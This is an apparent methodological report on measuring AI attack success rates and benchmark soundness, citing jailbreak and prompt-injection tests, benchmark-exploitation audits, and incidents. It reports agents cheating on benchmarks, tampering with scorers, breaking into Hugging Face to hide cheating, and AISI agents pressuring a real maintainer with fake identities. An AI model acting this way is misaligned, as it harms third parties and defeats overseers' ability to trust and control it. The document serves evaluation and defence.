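| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
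| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The computer-use and coding tests had almost the same share of successful attempts, but the weaknesses are quite different. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so engineers could start by finding out what is wrong there. In the coding test, the successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, so fixing any one of them would leave most of the problem in place.

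The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 to check incoming material for injected instructions, the share of successful attempts in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a developer who published only one count could make the probes look slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

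The ratio between two models' attack success rates also depends on K. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 selected attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of about 15. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%, a ratio of 10. Such ratios usually shrink as K grows because no success rate can exceed 100%, although VentureBeat wrote that Opus 4.5's advantage over its rivals "compounds over repeated attempts". Sol's results are also a reason for some caution about OpenAI's near-zero rates for GPT-5.6 on attacks like those it had trained against.

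Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the other company's models through public services that may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the other company's models, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead.

### Recording every attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. "Top-1" means different things in different papers. Readers usually can't correct a bad comparison afterwards because few researchers record results in enough detail, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

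If testers record the outcome of every attempt on every goal, anyone can recalculate the results for a smaller number of attempts. Suppose the testers made m attempts on a goal and c of them succeeded. If someone had picked k of those attempts at random, the chance of including at least one success would be

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 9.8%. Averaging this over all the goals gives the best-of-ten rate, without assuming that the goals are equally hard. Two studies with different budgets can then be compared at the smaller one.

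The calculation works only if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. For an attacker that learns as it goes, testers need the running count of achieved goals described earlier.

Testers also need to say which attempts they left out. In some of its browser tests, Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and may never open the page with the hostile instructions. Counting every planted attack would make a model look safe when it had only failed to reach that page. But a company might also care how often its assistant opens such pages, so testers should report both the number of attacks planted and the number encountered.

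### What a few runs can show

Attacks on cyber ranges are slow and expensive to run, so testers often have only a dozen results. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy, for example, don't show that it would succeed every time. A model with a 90% chance of success on each run would have a 28% chance of succeeding in all 12.

To find the lowest true success probability that fits such a result, statisticians look for the value of p at which 12 successes in a row would be just barely believable. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound is the solution of

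p¹² = 0.025,

which is about 74%. Twelve perfect runs are therefore strong evidence that the model usually succeeds, but weak evidence that it almost always does.

When every attack fails, testers need only an upper bound on the success rate, so they can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that bound. The 3/n rule for clean runs comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is approximately 3/n.

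| Number of runs | Lower bound if all succeed (two-sided) | Upper bound if none succeed (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 63% |
| 5 | 48% | 45% |
| 12 | 74% | 22% |
| 30 | 88% | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 3% |

With very few runs, the 3/n rule gives a bound that is too high. For 12 failures it gives 25%, while the exact figure is 22%. Five failures in a row are too few to reassure an engineer, because they are still consistent with an attack that works almost half the time.

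These bounds also assume that the testers fixed the number of runs in advance. If they stop as soon as they have an impressive streak, or discard inconvenient runs afterwards, the real uncertainty is greater.

### When the runs are not independent

Anthropic's browser tests show why testers have to decide what counts as one trial. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the scenarios are independent examples of the situations that matter, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of those situations that an attacker could break within ten attempts.

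Ten attempts on the same page share a layout, a task and probably the same weaknesses, so they contain less information than attempts on ten different pages. The 1,290 attempts therefore don't justify a bound of 0.23%, which treats them as independent. Anthropic's results without the safeguards show how much successes can cluster on a few pages. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

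Statisticians estimate the effect of this with a correlation, ρ, between the results of attempts on the same scenario. If each scenario gets m attempts, n attempts in total are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3 in the browser tests, the 1,290 attempts are worth about 350. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 129, because each scenario either always falls or never does.

Repeated runs on a single network are the extreme case. If the 12 runs on Zero Energy each started afresh, the lower bound of 74% applies to the model's success rate on that network. But the runs count as only one success in one trial when estimating how many similar networks the model could take over, which gives a lower bound of 2.5%.

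The 2.5% success rate may not hold on other networks, so any wider conclusion has to rest on an expert's judgement of how typical this network is, or on tests of more networks. If testers have the budget for 12 runs and want to know about companies in general, they would do better to run the model once on each of 12 networks than 12 times on one, though the cost of building the other 11 networks is an obstacle.

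### Checking the controls first

A success rate is only useful when compared with something else, and testers should make sure they compare it with a working system. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to confirm that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise they can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

Suppose an attacker gets a £700 refund from an assistant that shouldn't be able to pay more than £500 without approval. An ordinary, honest claim for £700 might also have succeeded because nobody had connected the limit to the payment system. Without testing such a claim first, the engineers might conclude that clever wording can defeat the limit and spend a month training the assistant to resist it. OWASP recommends sending test commands directly to the software that controls access, without going through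 the language model. This shows whether the limit holds even when the model has been fooled.

Because language models give different answers to the same input, OWASP wants testers to repeat each test and report a rate instead of a single pass or fail. The check on the controls should also be repeated and reported as a rate, because a limit that works on one honest claim might still fail on one in ten.

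### The plain request, repeated

A good baseline for a new jailbreak method is the plain harmful request, sent as many times as the jailbreak is attempted. Without this baseline, testers may credit the method with successes that came from repeated attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on the large jailbreak comparison with 160 prompts. That study had tested 17 methods with about 50 tries each but gave the plain requests only one try, and Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of them. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's outputs very random, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88 ± 0.04 on the same model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

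The difference between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't reliable, because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers. A judge's false positives also add up over 50 tries, so the true rate for the repeated plain requests could be well below 0.83. The same problem affects the jailbreaks, which also had about 50 tries.

Even with these doubts, the result undermines the claim that most of the 17 methods were better than repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request. A defender can use these baselines to choose between protections. If plain repetition does nearly as well as the cleverest jailbreak, a limit on repeated requests may be more useful than a filter that recognizes jailbreak wording.

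### The same system without its defence

To show that a defence works, testers have to attack the same system with the defence switched off. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.5 as a browser assistant. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company that saw only the 7.6% figure might have credited the old safeguards with stopping more than 90% of attacks, but the model alone stopped 92%. Each figure comes from between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be due to chance.

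An undefended baseline can also show how much a system depends on its defences. In Anthropic's newer browser tests, no attack succeeded against either Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5 when the strongest safeguards were on. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 9. A fault in the safeguards would therefore put users of Mythos 5 in much more danger than users of Sonnet 5, even though the two systems look equally safe when protected.

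Testers need to let the attacker adapt separately to the defended and undefended versions. Otherwise, comparing the two supports only the claim that the defence stops the attacks in the test.

### An older model, tested again

To show that attackers or targets have improved, testers need an earlier model as a baseline, as GPT-5.6 Sol was for the newer models on Zero Energy. They should rerun the older model instead of copying its score from an old report.

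In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious coding requests. By September it had updated the test, and it reported 83.6% for Opus 5 and 90.3% for the new Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement of 6.7 percentage points, but comparing Mythos 5.1 with the July figure would have shown only 1.3. Sonnet 5's score also fell, from 92.4% to 90.7%. It was almost level with Mythos 5.1 on the updated test, but its old score would have put it about two points ahead.

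Comparing results from different attackers can cause a larger error. With 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 10.0% of cases in the coding test of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 33%, in the 2026 test of Opus 5. These results can't show whether Opus 5 is more or less robust than Opus 4.5, because the attacker in the 2026 test had already trained on the same 40 scenarios against other models. That attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 scenarios, so Opus 5 was an improvement on its immediate predecessor.

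Old tests can also become too easy to be useful. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. When a baseline already withstands nearly every attack, the test can no longer measure progress.

### Existing tools and human experts

Before claiming that an AI attacker finds flaws a defender would otherwise miss, testers should compare it with the tools the defender already has. For software, that tool might be a fuzzer, a program that feeds its target huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. For the refund assistant, it could be a simple script that fills names and amounts into known scam emails.

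Suppose an AI agent finds 12 flaws and a fuzzer finds 10 of the same ones. The agent has added two, and whether they are worth its price depends on how serious they are. Both need the same budget, since otherwise the agent may have found more flaws because more was spent on it. If the fuzzer is much cheaper, the defender should probably run it first and then use the agent to look for flaws it missed.

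Human experts are the right baseline for claims that AI can replace skilled attackers or make their work cheaper. AISI's estimate that a person would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones" roughly indicates the task's difficulty, but it doesn't come from a head-to-head test of humans and AI. A proper comparison would give both the same starting access, information and definition of success.

They would also get equal time, but their costs could differ. Suppose an expert charges £800 for a day and has a 60% chance of breaking into a network, while an AI agent costs £80 for a run of the same length and has a 20% chance. If each gets one day, the expert is more likely to succeed. But an attacker could buy ten runs of the agent for £800, and if the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The expert would still be the better choice if the defenders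 would notice the first failed attack and close the hole.

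## Whether the test was sound and can be repeated

Suppose the testers give their AI attacker a server to work from, and the refund company's payment log is on the same server. The attacker could trick the assistant into paying, or it could add a line to the log itself. A program that checks the log would count both as successes, and extra runs wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argued in May 2026 that security tests are especially prone to this problem. These tests measure how well an agent finds and exploits flaws, and they are themselves software with flaws. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, a capable agent may find the test easier to break than the library. The test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target. They think benchmark designers have yet to recognize this.

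### BrokenBench

Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark of programs that each have one known vulnerability. Each program runs in a container, a software compartment meant to separate it from the rest of the machine. The agent can read the source code, run the program and use analysis tools. It must name the type of flaw, find the faulty function and write a working exploit. The correct answers are on the host machine, outside the containers.

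In one example, a badly configured container lets the agent reach the host, where it reads the answers and submits them for every program without analysing any. An agent in that position might instead alter the scoring program so that wrong answers pass. Either way, it would get a perfect score.

Published solutions inflate scores more gradually, even when the agent does nothing wrong. BrokenBench came out in 2024. By 2026, developers have fixed most of the flaws and detailed accounts of them are online, so the training data for a 2026 model probably includes some of the answers. Suppose the model can solve 30% of flaws that are new to it and 80% of those whose solutions were in its training data. If that data includes published solutions for 60 of 100 programs, the model will score 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), twice its success rate on new flaws.

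An agent can get credit for a crash in its own code. It may also miss a real flaw because it accidentally repaired it while changing the program to study it.

How much these errors matter depends on the claim. Criminals can read published solutions too, so a company that is slow to install patches should worry about the 60%. A developer who wants to know whether AI will find unknown flaws should look at the 30%. A score the agent got by tampering with the scoring program is no evidence about either risk, though the tampering may show that the agent can break into something else.

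### An audit of agent benchmarks

As evidence that the problem is real, Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers built an agent to exploit eight widely used benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

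*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool the same team built to automate the method. A coding agent maps how a benchmark works, searches it for eight recurring kinds of flaw, and builds a run that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The run must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

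Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scorer relied on results from an environment that the agent's submission could alter, a design mistake that exposed nearly all 500 of the benchmark's software-repair tasks.

The audit proves that agents could fake these scores, but it doesn't show that any published score is false, because the researchers told their agent to cheat. Also, most of the benchmarks measure ordinary software and web work rather than attacks. Still, the flaws seem common. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks they examined, including one that an agent could sometimes pass by doing nothing.

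### Cheating without instructions

Models also cheat without being asked to. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software projects it was supposed to repair. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

AISI found that every leading model it examined tried to cheat in cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says "cheating" here needn't imply an intention to deceive. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

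An attempt to cheat doesn't always change the score. NIST searched its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, for agents that had found solutions online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Even when testers know which successes involved cheating, they can't fully correct the score, because they don't know how many of those tasks the model would have solved anyway. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 14 of those 60, its score without cheating would be between 46 and 60.

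The most serious known case resembles BrokenBench. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first said the agents had taken test solutions from the company's database. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI later traced the incident back to May and said the agents had already cheated and were trying to learn how to hide it from a check that was never going to happen.

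A defender should disregard any ExploitGym score obtained this way. But the break-in is better evidence of what AI agents can do to a real company than a legitimate score would have been.

### Protecting the test

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between inner protections, which rely on the agent's willingness to do the intended task, and outer protections, which limit what it can do. They say current benchmarks depend almost entirely on the agent's good behaviour. They recommend hardware-enforced isolation, separate privileges for the agent and the answers, and an independent check that the agent completed the task. In the refund test, the payment log should be on a machine that the attacker can't reach.

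This separation is much easier to build in from the start than to add later. Wang and colleagues had a second agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack had exploited it. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better isolation and more predictable scoring. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Where the agent and the scorer ran in the same process, new patches didn't help much. Testers should therefore run an adaptive attacker against their test before they trust it, as they would with a defence.

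The attacker needs a budget, as in any attack experiment. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest telling an agent to cheat and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent fails after spending, say, $10,000. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee security. The result is most convincing when solving the intended tasks costs much less than that, since an agent then has little reason to cheat.

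**Canaries**, random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look, can reveal a breach that the protections failed to prevent. For example, testers can put a false answer in the folder that holds the real ones. If the agent submits it, they know that the agent got into the folder and can discard the run. But an agent that alters the scoring program without copying a canary would go unnoticed, so the absence of canaries in the answers doesn't prove that a run was clean.

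**New tasks** reduce the advantage of having read old solutions. Security researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s for over a decade, although these were obsolete within two years of release. Tests now become outdated faster. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a red-teaming company, who says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such agents, but AISI has had a similar problem with its private tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit.

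Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. But when the tasks change, a higher score could mean that the model is better or that the tasks are easier. They propose keeping some tasks fixed for comparisons over time and drawing others from recently disclosed flaws. AI agents could write the new tasks cheaply, but if the agent that writes them has the same blind spots as the agent under test, the benchmark won't reveal those blind spots.

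**Reviewing the agent's actions** can reveal problems that the final score doesn't show. Testers can read the transcript, which logs the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and they can monitor its files and network traffic from outside. Reading a few transcripts is unlikely to be enough. If an agent cheated in 4 of 400 runs, someone who reads 20 at random has about an 81% chance of missing every case. NIST recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts, and it asks testers to describe how they did the review.

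### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI had a containment failure of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

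AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond it. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes went beyond the range too.

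These actions also undermined the test as a measurement. Attacking a stranger's software project doesn't show how well an agent can attack the simulated network. Seventeen of the 19 actions AISI identified came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. Those nine runs can't be treated as independent samples of the model's behaviour, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

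AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These measures should make its tests safer and its results more accurate.

### Three kinds of repetition

A sound test can still produce a result that nobody else gets. "Repeatable" can mean that reanalyzing the original records gives the same number, that the same attack works again, or that a different attack experiment shows the same effect.

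**Rerunning the code** means applying the testers' scoring program to their saved records. This takes almost no effort and catches mistakes in scoring and arithmetic. Shaw could correct an inflated success rate because the new harness had saved every tool call. The old benchmark's statistical tests, by contrast, used counts that someone had calculated from rounded percentages. But rescoring can't fix a faulty experiment. The hostile instructions that never reached an agent left no results to rescore, so Shaw had to run those attacks again.

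**Repeating the attack** means making new attempts on the same version of the target, with the same attacker and settings. This shows whether the original success was a fluke or depended on something specific to that run.

**Changing the attacker or the target** shows how general an effect is. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model, so no single model was responsible for the result. But this check reused the same tasks. Better evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI progress on software engineering, whose data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two organisations tested many of the same models, so their results aren't fully independent, but the fast pace is evidently not just a result of AISI's choice of tasks.

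| Decision | Repetition needed |
|---|---|
| Repair a weakness | Repeat the attack on the same version, before and after the repair |
| Decide which weakness to repair first | Rerun the scoring, and repeat the attacks often enough to estimate their rates |
| Choose between two filters | Repeat the attacks on both, and try another attacker if fraudsters are likely to adapt |
| Set a security budget for coming years | Look for the same trend with other models and other tests |
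| Use one defence in many products | Test it on several of those products, with several attackers |

Testers may be unable to repeat an attack after a repair because they don't have access to the repaired system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a jailbreak that AISI developed in six hours and that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so anyone relying on the repair had no repeat test to show whether it stopped the attack.

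### Why repeats fail

An attempt to repeat an attack can fail by chance. If an attack works 5% of the time, a second team that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence that the first team made a mistake or, if they come after a repair, that the repair worked.

The model under attack may also have changed while keeping the same name. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, gave models a secret to keep and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. If a report gave one of these rates and named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", the rate would be correct for the version tested but off by a factor of more than three for the other.

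Open-weight models have a similar problem, even though anyone can keep a copy. People often compress them by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization). Evertz and colleagues tested two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B from different sources. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one and 58% on the other, while the rates for the uncompressed copies were almost equal, at 18% and 19%. But compression doesn't always weaken a model's resistance. Attacks succeeded less often on one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 than on the uncompressed version.

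Researchers seldom report exactly which model they used. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 53 didn't identify their models precisely and another nine did so only in part. None of them discussed the omission.

If a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the attack. Testers can partly address this by also attacking an open-weight model, which will remain available. Others can then check the method, but they still can't confirm the result for the withdrawn model. Evertz and colleagues criticize 34 of the 72 papers for drawing conclusions about untested models.

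Published code may not be enough to repeat a test. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that had released at least some material. Some releases contained only selected prompts or code, without the scripts needed to score the results. Others were complete but depended on commercial models and online services that can change. Tests of agents are particularly hard to repeat because the same prompt can lead to different actions if the agent's memory or a tool's reply is different.

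### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The public debate about Claude Mythos Preview shows how an unclear version name can affect a decision. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The Decoder reported that the two models were about equally good at cyberattacks and suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview to a small group, since GPT-5.5 was already on public sale.

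Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint saved before the model was finished, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. Some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the early checkpoint, so people were judging the restrictions on the stronger version using results from the weaker one.

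The dates made the confusion worse. Epoch AI calls the released model the "April" version, but AISI's April results came from the early checkpoint. AISI tested the newer version later and reported its better results in May. Anyone matching models to results by month would have attributed the early checkpoint's results to the released model.

The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That increase could be due to chance, but Epoch AI also had results from several other benchmarks. However, it had to read some of AISI's figures off published charts. The public records of the ExploitBench benchmark left out the April version's runs, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm further details of a private benchmark run by the security company XBOW.

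Some differences between scores are hard to interpret even when the model is named correctly. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level challenges in AISI's April report and 68.6% in the later comparison. A different set of tasks or a few unlucky runs could explain the gap. Testers can spare readers this guesswork by reporting the exact model version, the date and the number of runs with every score.

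### Publishing attacks or withholding them

Testers have good reasons to keep some attacks secret. A person who couldn't write a jailbreak can copy one, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. Developers can update a model on their own servers, but they can't recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the 160 "harmful" requests in a jailbreak comparison, and found that many were harmless. Ding and Wu examined what the agent had submitted in CyberGym, which let them estimate how many of the successes had triggered the wrong flaw. Neither problem would have been visible in a table of success rates. A company that sells both a test and a defence also has an interest in results that nobody can check.

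The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because reviewers can check a lot without seeing the attacks, including whether the goals are harmful, how the scoring works and how many attempts each goal took. Testers can usually publish all of this information and withhold only the wording of the attacks and any dangerous answers.

**Staged release** means telling the people who can fix a weakness before telling everyone else. Before publishing its report on its July incident, AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project involved, and helped remove what the agents had left behind. Testers who find a jailbreak might give the developer 90 days to fix it, then publish the attack once the repair is in place. This works less well for open-weight models because many people will keep using the old version.

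**Trusted outsiders** can repeat an attack or inspect the records in private. AISI plans to have METR review its incident. METR and the safety group Redwood Research have already examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in, but iTnews reports that they relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying. An independent review is of little use unless the reviewers have enough time and staff to read the evidence. Outsiders can also hold the test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images.

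**Logs without attack content** list every attempt's goal, time, cost and outcome, but not the attack text. Readers can use them to recalculate success rates, but not to check whether the judge was right. The testers could let an outsider check that by reading a random sample of the full records. If the outsider checks 60 reported successes and finds no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5% for the share of false successes.

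Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld attacks, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the testers later show the file to a reviewer, the reviewer can use the hash to confirm that they haven't replaced it with a more convincing one.

### A minimum record

Testers have no settled standard for what to record. NIST said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The list below combines the details that Baek and colleagues recommend recording for agents, those that Shaw's harness saves automatically, and those that the cases above show are necessary.

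| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of the attacker, target and judge, with dates of use, and the source and compression of any open-weight copy |
| Software and settings | The harness, prompts, tool versions, permissions and active safeguards |
| Starting conditions | The contents of the agent's memory, the files and accounts in the environment, and any internet access |
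| Attacks | The full set, or a hash of it and the name of whoever holds the original |
| Attempts | Every tool call, result and outcome, including failed runs and the reason for excluding any run |
| Scoring | The code or written rules, and the sample that people labelled to check the judge |
| Integrity of the test | How testers separated the agent from the answers, how they reviewed its actions and what they found |

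Before publishing, the testers can give this record to a colleague who had no part in the work. For the refund test, the colleague should be able to calculate the 40% from the saved attempts, rebuild the assistant as it was on the day of the test and try some of the successful emails again. If the assistant now refuses them all, the colleague should be able to use the record to find out whether the model, the mail filter or the wording of the assistant's instructions has changed.

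## How test results compare with real systems and real attacks

Suppose the refund company compares the test with its own records. Over the past year the assistant answered 10,000 emails about refunds, and staff caught three frauds. That is 0.03%, compared with 40% in the test. Both figures can be correct because every email in the test was an attack, while nearly all of the real ones came from honest customers. Staff also count only the frauds they notice, and the best frauds are hard to tell from genuine claims.

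Records like these are field evidence, which comes from working systems and real attackers. They reflect things that tests rarely reproduce, such as tired employees, forgotten machines and criminals who pick their targets for profit. But the company doesn't control the attacks as a tester would. It doesn't know how many fraudsters tried, how often each one tried or what tools they had, so it can't calculate an attack success rate from its records.

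Some evidence falls between a laboratory test and a crime report. Companies use AI to search their own software for flaws, and testers let AI agents attack copies of real systems. In both cases the target is real or copied from a real one, but the people using the AI are trying to help rather than commit a crime.

### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in finding vulnerabilities and in writing exploits for them. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

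For exploits, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The released version of Mythos Preview (not the weaker checkpoint used in some comparisons) was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level the trend would have predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

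Much of the lead came from a few tests that the best models had not yet mastered, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's cyber ranges. Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score there, and it found that the choice of ceiling made little difference as long as it was at least 50%. The seven-month lead is therefore fairly solid as a laboratory result. But most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw, often one described to it in advance, and give little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw itself.

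Epoch AI used field data because it knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It counted the publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 of the companies that had used Mythos Preview on their own software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

### Better model or bigger budget

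The rise coincided with both the model's release and a large amount of new funding. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. An organisation that searches much harder will find more flaws even with the old tools.

The number of flaws found equals search spending multiplied by the number found per dollar. May's count, 3.6 times the baseline, is consistent with any of the combinations below.

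| Spending on searches, compared with 2025 | Flaws found per dollar, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 times as many |
| Twice as much | 1.8 times as many |
| 3.6 times as much | The same |
| Ten times as much | About a third as many |

Nobody can tell which row is right without knowing how much these organisations spent in 2025. Even the last row wouldn't prove that the new model was worse. The easiest flaws tend to turn up first, so spending ten times as much would normally uncover fewer than ten times as many flaws.

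Organisations often record a flaw publicly some time after finding it, so the May count probably missed some flaws Mythos Preview had already found. But some of April's flaws may have come from searches that began before the model's release on 7 April.

Epoch AI cites some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, though recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

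Companies in the project were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies know their own software, but their accounts also don't show how much of the results came from the model and how much from the money spent.

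Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the practical gains in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Those gains could help a company with two security engineers more than a longer list of flaws would.

### What happened to curl

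The best-known sceptic was Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of curl, the data-transfer software in billions of devices. Heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that, after some trouble with access, a third party rather than Stenberg scanned the code with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI summarizes the result as one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) also said the scan found about twenty bugs and explained them well, with "barely any false positives" (presumably among all the reported bugs, not just the claimed vulnerabilities). But Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and called the excitement "primarily marketing".

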